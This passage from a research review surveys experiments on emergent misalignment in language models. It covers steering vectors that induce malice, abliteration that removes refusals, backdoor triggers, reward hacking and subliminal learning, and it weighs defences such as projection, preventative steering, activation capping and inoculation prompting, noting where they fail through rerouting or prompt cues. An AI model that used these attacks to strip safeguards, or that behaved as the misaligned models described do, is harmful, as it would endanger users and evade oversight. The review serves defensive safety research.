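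Afonin and colleagues explain this as a conflict between a model's safety goals and its tendency to follow the context. Misalignment fell when they told models to prioritise safety and rose when they told them to prioritise the context. These results are only modest evidence for the explanation, since an instruction to be safe would probably reduce harmful answers whatever had caused them.

If the explanation is right, it suggests that fine-tuning and in-context examples work differently. A fine-tuned model gives harmful answers to ordinary questions without any bad examples in its prompt, so there is no conflict between safety and context to resolve. A defence that taught models to put safety ahead of context might therefore not work against fine-tuning. The same data can also have different effects through the two routes. In the results that Schreiber and Goldstein cite, insecure code had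 no effect when used as in-context examples.

### Steering vectors

Dunefsky searched for a steering vector that made Qwen2.5-Coder-14B complete a single programming task with malicious code, and repeated the search for four kinds of malicious code. With any of these vectors added, the model gave far more harmful answers to the standard eight questions. When asked what it would do as ruler of the world, for example, it mentioned surveillance in 2 to 27 of 100 answers, depending on the vector, and in none without steering. Each run also included a second vector that weakened refusals, but that vector alone caused much less misalignment.

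Steering strength changed the kind of behaviour as well as the amount. In a test of one vector on one question, moderate strengths mostly produced general malice, such as plans to suppress dissent. At high strengths, the answers turned into code and talk of hacking, which the search had optimised for. A defence tested at one strength might therefore have to block a different behaviour at another.

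Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, made their vectors from fine-tuned models. They ran the original model and a version fine-tuned on insecure code on the same prompts and averaged the difference:

*v* = average of (*h*(fine-tuned) − *h*(original)),

where *h* is a layer's activation, averaged over the tokens of a prompt. They then added 3*v* to the original model at selected layers. On StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests, six steered models gave coherent harmful answers 11–58% of the time. The fine-tuned models did so 1–22% of the time, and the original models less than 3%. Vectors from models fine-tuned on secure code had no comparable effect.

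This differs somewhat from the behaviour that Betley and colleagues found. StrongREJECT measures whether a model complies with harmful requests, while the eight questions measure whether it expresses malice that nobody asked for. Cao and colleagues note that a model can become broadly misaligned and still refuse direct harmful requests. Their results show that steering can break refusals across many subjects, which may or may not be emergent misalignment in the original sense.

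The steered models also behaved differently from the fine-tuned ones. When Cao and colleagues varied the steering strength on Qwen3.5-27B, the rate of harmful answers was 0.32% at strength 1, peaked at 37.38% at 2.5 and fell to zero at 5, where the output was mostly incoherent. Strength 1 adds exactly the average change that fine-tuning made at the chosen layers, yet the fine-tuned model's rate was 19.81%. Much of the effect of fine-tuning must therefore come from something else, such as changes at other layers or changes that vary by prompt. Harmful answers from the fine-tuned models also contained much more stray code than those from the steered models.

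### Evidence for a shared cause

*Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2026) found that models fine-tuned on different bad data converge on the same direction in their activations. This direction is a model's average activations on misaligned answers minus its average activations on aligned ones. In slides, Soligo and colleagues report a cosine similarity above 0.8 between the models' directions, on a scale where 1 means identical, 0 perpendicular and −1 opposite. Adding the direction to an ordinary model's activations made it misaligned, and removing a direction computed from one model re-aligned models fine-tuned on other datasets.

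Soligo and colleagues also offer a reason for the convergence. They trained models to give bad advice in only one field by penalising changes in behaviour elsewhere. This narrow misalignment was less stable than general misalignment and needed a larger change to the weights to fit the training data equally well. Ordinary fine-tuning therefore tends towards general misalignment. This argument depends on changes to the weights, so it does not cover in-context examples.

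Wang and colleagues have better evidence of a link between fine-tuning and prompting. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activations down into many features, each with its own direction, and found one in GPT-4o that was more active in every misaligned fine-tuned model they examined. Strengthening this "toxic persona" feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the fine-tuned models behave better. It was also strongly active on jailbreaks that ask a model to play a character. This suggests that some prompts and some fine-tuning work through the same part of the model.

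Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, looked for a link between three kinds of failure. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B on answers written in an evil character, and trained other copies to show that character only after a trigger. They also wrote jailbreak prompts framed to suit the character. These prompts succeeded 0–1% of the time on the original models, but 76% of the time on the evil Llama and 81% on the evil Qwen. In the triggered models, success reached 89% and 95% with the trigger present. Without the trigger, these models still refused at least 95% of harmful requests.

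Su and colleagues measured how far Qwen's activations pointed along an "evil" direction. The value was high for successful jailbreaks, with or without a trigger, and near normal for harmful requests that failed. They conclude that all three failures share a representation of character, but describe the evidence as correlational.

Two features of the design weaken that conclusion. First, the activations came from the models' answers, which were harmful text when a jailbreak succeeded and refusals when it failed. Activations from harmful text might point along the evil direction whatever caused the model to produce it. Second, the jailbreak prompts had almost no effect on the original models. They brought out a character that fine-tuning had installed, so the result doesn't show that prompting alone can produce it.

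### Evidence against

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) found in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that the convergence depends on the format of the training data. In Olmo-3.1-32B, an open model, the directions from bad medical and bad financial advice had a similarity of 0.77, close to what Soligo and colleagues had reported. The directions from bad medical advice and insecure code were practically unrelated, with a similarity of −0.04. Rewriting bad advice as code, or code as advice, also cut misalignment by about half on average. Soligo and colleagues' slides list insecure code among the datasets that converge, so the two groups disagree on this case, possibly because they used different models.

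Li and colleagues then tried removing one model's direction from another. Removing the medical-advice model's own direction cut its misalignment from 4.48% to 1.30%, but removing the insecure-code model's direction raised it to 15.28%. In this case, a defence built for one dataset worsened misalignment in a model trained on another, even though the attack route was fine-tuning for both.

They also compared fine-tuning directly with prompting. For each test question, they measured how far the original model's activations were from its average activations on the insecure-code training prompts. They correlated this distance with how evil the answers were. A negative correlation means that questions closer to the training data got more evil answers.

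| Model | Fine-tuned on insecure code | Told to be evil | Eight evil examples in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | −0.856 | −0.079 | +0.228 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | −0.644 | −0.280 | −0.005 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | −0.645 | −0.663 | +0.773 |
| Gemma-3-27B | −0.836 | +0.693 | +0.720 |
| Average | −0.745 | −0.082 | +0.429 |

Li and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning is fundamentally different from giving a model an evil persona by prompting. The table supports this less well than the averages do, because telling Olmo to be evil gave about the same correlation as fine-tuning it. The eight in-context examples were evil answers to general questions, so there was no reason to expect their effect to be strongest near programming data. A fairer test would measure distance from the examples, or use insecure code in the prompt.

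Fine-tuning may also damage the model in ways that a prompt can't. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) asked models to answer questionnaires while playing various characters. After harmful fine-tuning, the answers were more extreme and less consistent for the same character, and in Qwen3-235B the activations for different characters varied along fewer dimensions. If this means the model has partly lost its ability to represent characters, suppressing an evil character would not restore that ability.

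Even two fine-tuning attacks can work differently. In *No Two Devils Alike*, Leong, Cheng and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on either ten explicitly harmful examples or ten that changed the model's identity. Both attacks raised its harmfulness score from nearly 1 to about 4.5 on a five-point scale. In the original model, a simple classifier could use the activations from about layer 14 onwards to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. The explicit attack sharply reduced the classifier's accuracy beyond layer 19. The identity attack hardly changed it, so that model's activations still distinguished harmful requests even though it no longer refused them. When the researchers started an answer with a refusal, the model given the identity attack was also more likely than the other to go on to produce unsafe content. Leong and colleagues conclude that different attacks need different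 defences.

A direction can also suppress a behaviour well but cause it only weakly. Syed (2026), in *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned four small models from different families on insecure code and counted how many of 115 answers to non-programming prompts contained stray code. In the fine-tuned models, subtracting each model's direction reduced the count by 21 to 51. Adding it to the original models left the count unchanged at 4 in three and raised it only to 14 in the fourth.

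Part of this asymmetry may come from the set-up. Syed added the direction only at the last layer and the last token of the prompt, with a strength of at most 1, and Cao and colleagues also found almost no effect at strength 1. Stray code is also a rough measure of misalignment. But OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (2025) describes a similar asymmetry in GPT-4o, using a different method and a proper misalignment score. Bad-advice training weakened a feature associated with the model's normal assistant role. Strengthening it again brought misalignment below 1% in every fine-tuned model, but many of the features that worked best for re-alignment caused little misalignment when weakened. OpenAI calls such features "protective" and distinguishes them from those that actively cause misalignment.

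### What similar directions imply for a defence

Suppose a defence removes direction *u* from the activations, and another route changes them by a vector *v* whose cosine similarity with *u* is *c*. The part of *v* that survives has length

√(1 − *c*²) × |*v*|.

A similarity of 0.8 counts as high agreement between two models, but it still leaves 60% of the original length, which can be a sizeable gap in a defence. An attacker who steers could restore the full length by making the vector 1.67 times as strong. Dunefsky's four code vectors all caused broad misalignment, yet their median similarity was only 0.27, at which 96% of the length remains.

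The formula gives the length of what remains but not its effect on behaviour. The remaining 60% might be harmless, or it might contain everything that causes the behaviour. In Olmo, the similarity between directions poorly predicted the effect of removing one. By the formula, removing the insecure-code direction should have left the medical-advice direction almost intact, but misalignment more than tripled.

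Causing a behaviour by steering along a direction is also weak evidence that blocking that direction will prevent the behaviour. Vetter and colleagues found a single feature in Gemma 3 27B that produced misalignment in 62% of answers, compared with 35% from fine-tuning. But the features that caused the most misalignment in Qwen and Gemma 2 did not consistently re-align fine-tuned versions of those models. A direction can be sufficient to cause a behaviour without being necessary for it, and blocking the direction only works as a defence if it is necessary on every route the defence is meant to block. Nadaf's experiments with removing and injecting a persona subspace address this more directly.

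The routes may not produce the same mixture of harms. Wang and colleagues found that strengthening the toxic persona feature increased illegal recommendations but not factual errors, and that no single feature reproduced any fine-tuned model's mixture of harms. Suppressing the toxic persona feature could stop illegal recommendations without stopping false medical claims.

Low similarity doesn't rule out transfer either, because a defence can act at a point the routes share. Leong and colleagues' two attacks diverged in the upper layers, but the classifier still recognised harmful requests at layers 14 to 16 after both. A filter that reads those layers might therefore catch harmful requests after either attack, while one that reads the upper layers would miss many after the explicit attack. A filter for harmful requests would be little use against emergent misalignment, where the question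 is usually harmless and only the answer is harmful.

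## Does blocking a behaviour's internal direction block every route to it?

Nobody has shown that blocking a behaviour's internal direction blocks every route to it. In the best result so far, removing a few directions from a model's activations during fine-tuning cut emergent misalignment from 27.7% of answers to zero. That experiment tested the defence only against fine-tuning. In other experiments on similar directions, misalignment fell by about a third, stayed the same, came back later or doubled, depending on when and how the researchers intervened.

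### Removing a direction and pushing against it

Let *h* be the activations at one layer, and let *u* be a direction of length 1. The dot product *u*·*h* measures how far the activations point along *u*. Projection removes that component:

*h* → *h* − (*u*·*h*)*u*.

The component is then zero, whatever it was before. Several directions span a subspace. To remove a subspace, the defender builds a matrix *Q* whose columns are perpendicular unit vectors that span it, then computes *h* − *QQ*ᵀ*h*.

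Signed steering adds a fixed amount of the direction:

*h* → *h* + α*u*.

A positive α pushes the activations towards the behaviour and a negative α pushes them away, by an amount that doesn't depend on their starting value. If their component along the direction is 3, projection takes it to 0, and steering with α = −4 takes it to −1. If it is already 0, projection changes nothing and the same steering takes it to −4.

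The two operations differ more during training, because the weights adapt to whichever is applied. Suppose the original model's component is 0 and the training data are easiest to fit when it is 5. Ordinary fine-tuning changes the weights until they produce 5. If a defender subtracts 4 throughout training, the weights must produce 9 for the later layers to receive 5, and the component stays at 9 once the subtraction stops. If the defender adds 5 instead, the later layers already receive 5, so changing the component would not improve the fit. Under projection, the later layers receive 0 whatever the weights produce, so changing the component would not improve the fit either. This simplified example explains why pushing a model towards a bad behaviour during training can protect it from learning that behaviour, and why pushing it away can make the learned behaviour stronger.

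### A persona subspace found before fine-tuning

Before any fine-tuning, Nadaf extracted a four-dimensional subspace from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct's activations for each of four fields (medicine, finance, sport and code), using twelve pairs of system prompts per field. For each pair, the model processed the same answer twice, once after a prompt describing the answer's writer as reckless and harmful, and once after a prompt describing the writer as cautious and helpful. Because the answer was identical, the difference in activations reflected the description of the writer.

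The four persona subspaces overlapped by 0.513 on a scale from 0 to 1, where chance would give about 0.0008. Writing-style subspaces built in the same way overlapped more across fields (0.801), so a high overlap alone doesn't show that the model has a shared "reckless author". Style accounted for only about 18% of the shared persona subspace, which is better evidence that the persona directions aren't just style directions.

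Nadaf then chose one version of the subspace, with up to four directions at each of layers 18, 24 and 30, and used it unchanged in several experiments. The fine-tuning used a dataset of bad financial advice and low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added weights without changing the original ones.

| Use of the persona subspace | Misaligned answers | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Projection during fine-tuning | 0.0% | 27.7% without it, 27.5% with a random subspace |
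| Projection after fine-tuning, while the model answers | 17.7% | 27.9% without it, 28.2% with a random subspace |
| Removal from the weight gradient during fine-tuning | 26.6% | 26.7% without it |
| Injection into the untouched model | 45.4% | 0.0% with a random vector |

The first result covers 2,100 answers from models trained with three seeds. Nadaf switched the projection off before testing, so the result reflects what the weights had learned rather than the projection's effect on the answers. The result also held for bad advice on extreme sports, where the rate was 25.9% after training without the projection and 0.0% after training with it. After a second pass through the financial data, the rates were 25.3% without the projection and 0.02% with it.

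The persona subspace overlaps with the direction for the model's usual assistant character (cosine similarity 0.565), so projection might have worked by disturbing ordinary assistant behaviour. Nadaf repeated the experiment with only the part of the subspace at right angles to the assistant direction, and misalignment was still 0.0%.

Nadaf injected the subspace's leading direction into the activations at the same three layers of a model that had not been fine-tuned. Doses are expressed as a fraction of the activations' typical length. Misalignment was 0.0% at a dose of 0.10, 5.6% at 0.20 and 45.4% at 0.30, where 98% of answers were still coherent. At 0.50, fewer than 5% were coherent, which limits the dose an attacker can usefully apply.

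These results are stronger evidence of a link between fine-tuning and steering than the similarity scores in earlier work. In this model, fine-tuning could not install the misalignment without the subspace, and steering along the subspace was enough to cause it. A test of defence transfer would inject the persona into the model trained under projection, or fill that model's prompt with bad examples. Nadaf ran neither test. There is some reason to expect that injecting the persona would still cause misalignment, because nothing in the protected training trained the later layers to stop responding to it.

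An operator could leave the projection on permanently. It would then cancel any injection made before it at the same layer, but an attacker could inject at a later layer. Anyone with the weights could also switch the projection off.

### Blocking the direction in the weights

Projecting the subspace out after fine-tuning removed only 36% of the misalignment (confidence interval 17% to 52%). The trained model may express the behaviour partly through other directions, or projection may be less effective at that stage. Nadaf's data don't show which explanation is correct.

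Misalignment developed as usual when Nadaf removed the persona subspace from the weight gradient. The gradient gives the change to each weight that would most reduce the training error, and filtering it kept the matrices that write to the model's activations from changing along the persona directions. One likely reason this failed is that these matrices can already write along those directions. Changes to other weights can alter their inputs so that they write more of the persona.

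When Nadaf did the opposite and kept only the part of the gradient inside the subspace, misalignment reached 11.5% and the model learned the bad financial advice much less well. The subspace is therefore a poor guide to which weight changes cause misalignment, even though blocking activations in it works well. The gradient experiments trained fewer parts of the model than the activation experiments did, so each result is comparable only with its own control.

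Nadaf also tested a defence that edits the weights directly, by projecting the subspace out of the matrices that write to the activations. This edit gave no protection against steering. The edited model began to favour misaligned answers at an injected dose of 0.15, the same as an unedited model, and above that dose its response rose about 1.2 times as steeply as the unedited model's.

The edit limits how much of the persona direction the weights can produce, but an injection supplies the direction from outside, and the later layers respond to it as before. A prompt that hinted at the unwanted behaviour also pushed the edited model past the threshold Nadaf used for relapse, much as conditional misalignment reappears when a prompt resembles the training data. The prompt test used only one setting. Both tests compared the probabilities the model assigned to prepared misaligned and aligned answers,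 rather than judging answers the model wrote itself.

### What the projection cost

Before the experiment, Nadaf required the protected model to keep its narrow trained behaviour, giving reckless financial advice, to within 5 percentage points. The rate of such advice instead fell from 90.2% to 0.0%.

Losing the narrow behaviour too would help a defender facing an attacker, but it is a problem for a developer with a legitimate use for that behaviour, such as a model that plays a crooked adviser in fraud training. The projection may have removed the model's ability to represent any bad character, and Nadaf did not run the test that would show this. The score is also weaker evidence than it appears, because it comes from the same alignment ratings as the misalignment rate, so anything that raises alignment everywhere must lower the score.

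All the results come from one model, fine-tuned with LoRA. The random subspace probably carries much less of the model's ordinary activity than the persona subspace, so a fairer control would remove directions that the model uses as heavily, but for something else.

### Steering away from the persona

In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) tried both operations on related models, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B. They computed the persona direction from already misaligned models, using the same subtraction as Soligo and colleagues. Some of their runs used LoRA and others used full fine-tuning, which updates every weight.

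| Operation | Training data and method | Without it | With it | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering away during training, 7B | Bad medical advice, full fine-tuning | 24.2% | 49.7% | 15.5–19.4% |
| Steering away during training, 32B | Bad medical advice, full fine-tuning | 19.2% | 28.4% | 12.0% |
| Projection during training, 32B | Insecure code, LoRA | 5.1% | 1.2% | 5.0% |
| Projection after training, 32B | Bad medical advice, full fine-tuning | 21.4% | 9.8% | about 22% |

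The first three rows cover three seeds each, and the last covers one. Nadaf reports the first result as a rise from 24% to 51%, but those figures come from a single seed. The average rise across three seeds is almost as large, and it occurs in every seed. Steering along a random direction lowered misalignment, so the rise looks even larger compared with that control than with no defence.

Drake and Eberstadt attribute the rise to training pushing the model further along the persona direction to make up for the subtraction, as in the example where the weights end up producing 9. They also suggest that the effect depends on the data. On their account, the persona is a shortcut when a model learns insecure code, and removing it forces the model to learn the coding habit without the persona. But bad medical advice is openly harmful, so the persona is part of what the model is learning, and training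 compensates when the direction is subtracted. They conclude that removing the direction can be counterproductive for such data.

Their experiments don't establish this, because they never compared projection and steering away on the same data, with the same method and at the same stage. Nadaf argues that the choice of operation explains the difference, since projection also lowered misalignment from bad medical advice. But that projection came after training, when training could no longer adjust the weights to compensate. Nadaf's own experiment is better evidence for the argument, because projection during training on openly harmful financial advice eliminated misalignment. But that experiment used LoRA. Projection during full fine-tuning on bad advice remains untested, as does steering away while training on insecure code with LoRA, which would show whether the data matters.

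Drake and Eberstadt also steered *towards* the persona during full fine-tuning on insecure code. Misalignment was 0.50% both with and without steering. They take this as evidence that broad misalignment is more than movement along one direction. But by their own account, adding a direction during training relieves the pressure to learn it, so there was little reason to expect a rise. A fall from 0.50% would have been almost impossible to detect.

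Their low starting rate on insecure code is a reason not to treat fine-tuning as one uniform route. On the same data, LoRA made the 32B model misaligned in 3.4% of answers, while full fine-tuning did so in only 0.3%. Bad medical advice produced rates above 20% with both methods. The amount of misalignment that a defence against the persona has to block therefore depends on both the training method and the data.

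The defence also has to remove the right direction. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on bad medical advice did not reduce its misalignment, but removing that model's own direction cut it by about half. Li and colleagues found the same mismatch between these two kinds of data in Olmo.

### Rerouting

A behaviour reroutes when a model starts producing it through internal features or layers the defence doesn't cover. The clearest case involves a penalty, which discourages the model from using certain features but doesn't stop it from using them.

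Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, first made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct misaligned by training it on bad financial advice. They used a sparse autoencoder to find features whose activity had changed, then steered with each candidate. They kept a feature only if it could both make the original model misaligned and repair the misaligned one. With these features chosen, they fine-tuned the original model again on the loss

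*L* = *L*(task) + λ*L*(block).

Here *L*(task) is the usual training error, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. For a feature that rises with misalignment, the penalty at each token is

max(0, *z* − *z*(original))²,

where *z* is the feature's activity in the model under training and *z*(original) is its activity in a frozen copy of the original model. For a feature that falls with misalignment, the two terms swap places. The penalty is zero unless training moves a feature in the harmful direction.

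Features found with the financial data also worked for other subjects. Averaged over six kinds of bad data, the penalty cut emergent misalignment by 93%. Incoherent answers rose by 2.72 percentage points, and the models became about 4% worse at giving the narrow bad advice. The penalty therefore prevented most of the broad misalignment while keeping the narrow behaviour, which Nadaf's projection did not do. Drake and Eberstadt's projection during training also left the narrow behaviour largely intact. Their model still wrote insecure code in 8.0% of cases, compared with 10.4% when a random direction was removed instead.

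When Ustaomeroglu and Qu continued the fine-tuning, misalignment returned even though the penalty was still active. They found evidence consistent with the behaviour moving to other features or layers, and changes to the method restored only part of the protection. Their main version applies the penalty only to selected features after the twentieth layer, which leaves many other places where the behaviour could form.

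A related penalty failed in the same way. Chen and colleagues (2025) studied persona vectors, which are directions for character traits, and penalised changes along a trait's direction during training. Nadaf reports that they found training pushed the model to represent the trait "using alternative directions in the activation space". Nadaf's projection still worked after a second pass through the data. It allows no activity in the subspace at the layers it covers, so training can't lower the error by accepting a small penalty. Two passes are still a mild test, and an attacker could train for longer or choose data that encourages rerouting.

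Rerouting can also happen without anyone trying to defeat an edit. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, built a projection into the weights of five open models. If *W* is a matrix that writes to the activations and *d* is the direction for refusal, the edited matrix is

*W*′ = *W* − *dd*ᵀ*W*.

The edited matrix can no longer write along *d*, so the edit has the same effect as projection but needs no extra code while the model runs. This edit is abliteration, the attack that Kabir and Tiganj also used. Two of the five models received a weaker version that removes only part of the direction. The average refusal rate fell from 90% to 6%.

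They then fine-tuned the edited models on a general instruction dataset in which about 0.1% of the answers were refusals. The refusal rate rose to 61%, yet training reversed at most 0.79% of the weight edit in any run. The models had learned to refuse again without undoing the edit that had stopped them. Someone who found the edit still in the weights could easily have concluded that it still worked.

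After reinforcement learning on a different dataset, refusal stayed at 7%. Glass and colleagues warn against attributing this to the training method, since the data and settings also differed. How strongly the data opposes an edit seems to matter more. A second edit, which made answers shorter, lasted better on average through the supervised training, where few examples opposed it. Even so, two of the five models largely went back to longer answers.

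The experiment doesn't show how refusal returned. Glass and colleagues suspect that the models used other directions. But training also changed the weights along *d* about 2.9 times as much as along a random direction, in a pattern nearly unrelated to the original one. A small new connection to *d*, active mainly on harmful requests, might be enough to restore refusal. Glass and colleagues did not try removing *d* a second time, which would help to distinguish the two explanations.

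Refusal, the behaviour that came back in this case, is desirable. A harmful behaviour could also come back after a developer edits out its direction, and a customer's ordinary fine-tuning data could restore it. Refusal may have been unusually easy to recover because the models had already learned it, but they would also have already learned any harmful behaviour that an edit suppressed without removing.

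### Preventative steering and activation capping

Chen and colleagues' successful defence, which they call preventative steering, adds the harmful direction during fine-tuning and removes it before anyone uses the model. This corresponds to adding 5 in the earlier example. The later layers already receive the harmful component, so fine-tuning doesn't need to change the weights to produce it. Nadaf notes that, as Chen and colleagues report, steering at a single layer doesn't always stop a model from acquiring the trait.

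The method was built for supervised fine-tuning and transfers imperfectly even to reinforcement learning, where it has also kept models from learning the intended task. Nobody appears to have tested whether a model trained this way resists bad examples in its prompt or a later steering attack. The method works by keeping the weights close to their original values, and the original model is vulnerable to both attacks, so the protected model should at best be about as vulnerable as the original.

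An experiment by Drake and Eberstadt shows that a direction derived from prompts can work well for attacking a model by steering but poorly for repairing one after fine-tuning. They followed Chen and colleagues' procedure to build an "evil" vector in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, using only system prompts that asked for evil or ethical behaviour. Injecting the vector made 11.5% of that model's answers misaligned, while injecting a random vector made none misaligned. But removing the evil vector from the model trained on bad medical advice did not help, as misalignment was 27.3% with the vector removed and 21.0% without any intervention. Removing that model's own direction reduced misalignment to 10.1%. Removing the evil vector at every layer lowered the rate to 7.6%, but only by making most of the answers incoherent.

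Activation capping starts from the good character instead of the bad one. In *The Assistant Axis* (2026), Lu and colleagues identify a direction *a* that separates a model's usual assistant character from other characters it can play. Capping keeps the activations from falling too far along that direction. If *a*·*h* drops below a chosen minimum τ, the operator makes up the difference:

*h* → *h* + (τ − *a*·*h*)*a*.

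Capping leaves the activations otherwise unchanged, so ordinary answers should change little. The defence runs while the model answers, and it targets prompts that draw the model into another character and long conversations in which it drifts away from its usual one. Nadaf reports that Lu and colleagues did not evaluate any fine-tuned models. It is therefore unknown whether capping also works against harmful fine-tuning.

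The most encouraging indirect evidence is that OpenAI repaired misaligned GPT-4o models using an assistant feature. OpenAI pushed the activations along that feature at every token, by a constant 0.4 times their typical length. Capping, by contrast, acts only when the activations cross a threshold. An operator would normally set that threshold on the original model, so it might be wrong for a model whose activations have shifted in fine-tuning.

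Nadaf's results give some reason for doubt. Removing only the part of the persona subspace at right angles to the assistant direction was enough to prevent misalignment, so the behaviour depended on activations that a cap doesn't control. An attacker could exploit the same gap with steering. A steering vector with a similarity of 0.565 to the assistant direction has 83% of its length at right angles to it, and the attacker could remove the rest so that the vector itself never pushes the activations below the cap. Testing capping on fine-tuned models would take little work, since misaligned versions of several open models are already public.

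## Do defences used during training hold for other kinds of training and other prompts?

Defences applied during training carry over fairly well to other kinds of training, but often fail when the prompt changes. Inoculation prompting, the best-studied of these defences, has reduced unwanted behaviour after supervised fine-tuning on many datasets and after reinforcement learning. The behaviour can still return when a later prompt resembles the training data, even if the prompt looks harmless.

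### Inoculation prompting in one example

Inoculation prompting means asking for the unwanted behaviour in the training prompts, so that the model does not show it by default afterwards. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) demonstrate it in *Inoculation Prompting* with two harmless habits, writing in capital letters and writing in Spanish. The developer wants only the capitals, but every answer in the training data has both. In one training example, the question is how many clips Natalia sold in total if she sold clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May. The answer, in capitalised Spanish, gives 24 for May and then 72 in total.

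The developer adds the system prompt "You always speak in Spanish" to every training example, leaving the questions and answers unchanged, and removes it after fine-tuning. Under a new system prompt asking for concise answers, Qwen2.5-7B trained this way replied in capitalised English 75% of the time and never in ordinary Spanish. When the added prompt asked for capitals instead, a model trained on the same data replied in uncapitalised Spanish 96% of the time. The separation was weaker under a plain "You are a helpful assistant" prompt, where the first model used capitalised English only 35% of the time.

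Tan and colleagues explain this by how surprising the training answer is. Take a simple choice between Spanish and English, and let *p* be the probability the model gives to Spanish. The usual training error is −log *p*, and its pull on the model's log-odds of choosing Spanish is

1 − *p*.

If the model would respond in Spanish 1% of the time without the added sentence, the pull is 0.99. If the sentence raises that to 95%, the pull is 0.05, and training puts little pressure on the model to become a Spanish speaker. Preventative steering uses the same idea but adds a direction instead of a sentence.

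One of their experiments supports this account. They taught Qwen2.5-7B that the character Alice speaks German and the character Bob speaks Spanish, then fine-tuned it on German answers with the system prompt "You are Alice." Bob still spoke Spanish afterwards. When they skipped the first step, the same fine-tuning made Bob speak German, so the prompt kept German from spreading to Bob only if it already predicted German answers.

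The added sentence also appears in every training example, so whatever the model does learn can become tied to it. The model may learn to be malicious when told to be, which is different from not learning malice. Both can happen in one training run, but only the first leaves the model with a trigger for malice.

### How far it carries across kinds of training

Tan and colleagues added the sentence "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to three narrow fine-tuning datasets that cause emergent misalignment in GPT-4.1: insecure code, small-scale cheating on tasks, and odd tastes in art and music. The sentence nearly eliminated broad misalignment in all three, while the models still learned the narrow behaviour. It also worked on GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen2.5-32B. The wording mattered a good deal, since "You are malicious" brought misalignment close to zero while "You are evil" was clearly weaker.

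The backdoor test used 6,000 insecure programs whose requests contained a trigger and 6,000 secure ones whose requests did not. The "malicious, evil" sentence had little effect by itself, but it worked when the researchers added that the assistant is evil only if the request contains "an unusual token". A defender therefore needs to suspect that a trigger exists, but doesn't need to know what it is or which examples are poisoned.

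A model can also pick up a trait from data unrelated to that trait, which researchers call subliminal learning. Tan and colleagues told GPT-4.1 to love owls, had it write lists of numbers, and fine-tuned another copy on about 30,000 of them. The share of answers naming the owl as a favourite animal rose from about 10% to 25%. Training prompts that mentioned owls prevented the rise, but a prompt about loving birds did not. A prompt about *hating* owls also prevented it, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the prompt must ask for the behaviour. Tan and colleagues suspect the model had simply learned to give the word "owl" more weight. They describe these results as preliminary.

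Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, a separate paper with the same main title, tested data that teaches a useful skill along with a bad habit. Supervision of this kind is imperfect because it rewards both. They tried four cases:

- Qwen2-7B learned programming from solutions that all cheated, by returning the value one visible test expected. Two of the four inoculation prompts left the model solving more problems properly than before training.
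- Llama 3 8B learned to score restaurant reviews from data in which any mention of ambience went with a high score. The best prompt recovered most of the accuracy that this false pattern had cost.
- Gemma 2B learned arithmetic from conversations in which the user was always right. Most prompts telling it that the user was correct made it less likely to agree with wrong answers later, usually with a small loss on the arithmetic.
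- Qwen2-7B learned to write persuasive replies from toxic Reddit posts. Four of five prompts made its replies less toxic than adding a safety instruction at test time did.

Small changes in wording could undo the effect. The prompt "Behave as if the above solution is correct" protected Gemma far better than "Respond as if the above solution is correct". Early experiments also suggested that protection weakens with longer training in both the programming and Reddit cases.

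Wichers and colleagues propose choosing the prompt that most strongly brings out the behaviour before training. The correlation between how strongly a prompt brought out a behaviour and how well it protected against it was 0.90 for the reviews, 0.69 for the Reddit replies, 0.57 for sycophancy and 0.57 for cheating by Mixtral, another model they trained on the programming data. The rule failed for Qwen2-7B, because no prompt made it cheat before training, yet some protected well. If inoculation works only by making the behaviour less surprising, those prompts should not have protected the model, unless they raised the probability of cheating by too little to show in sampled answers.

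Both groups used supervised fine-tuning. The main result for reinforcement learning comes from MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), whose models had learned reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task properly). *Conditional misalignment* reports that inoculation prompting cut the resulting emergent misalignment by 75–90%, and that Anthropic has started using it to train Claude. MacDiarmid and colleagues also rewrote recorded episodes to include permission to hack, then fine-tuned a model on them. This supervised version did not prevent misalignment, especially on tasks where the model acts as an agent. A defence that works in reinforcement learning can therefore fail when it is applied to recorded data.

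Like other defences applied during fine-tuning, inoculation works only if the defender controls the training run, and it does not make the model harder to fine-tune later.

### When the prompt resembles the training data

*Conditional misalignment* tests three common defences: inoculation, mixing benign examples into the data, and fine-tuning on good behaviour afterwards. All three seem to work on the eight usual questions. The researchers then asked the questions again with a cue from the training data, such as an instruction to give the answer as a Python string.

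| Training | Model | Cue | Misaligned without cue | Misaligned with cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% insecure code, 80% benign chat | GPT-4o | Answer as a Python string | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 20% insecure code, 80% benign chat | GPT-4.1 | Answer as a Python string | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 90% insecure code, 10% benign chat | GPT-4o | Answer as a Python string | Below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| 90% insecure code, 10% benign chat | GPT-4.1 | Answer as a Python string | Below 2.1% | 43.3% |
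| Insecure code, then 10,000 benign chats | GPT-4o | Answer as a Python string | 0.1% or less | 0.41% |
| Insecure code requested for teaching | GPT-4.1 | Question framed as class material | Near 0% | 7.1% |

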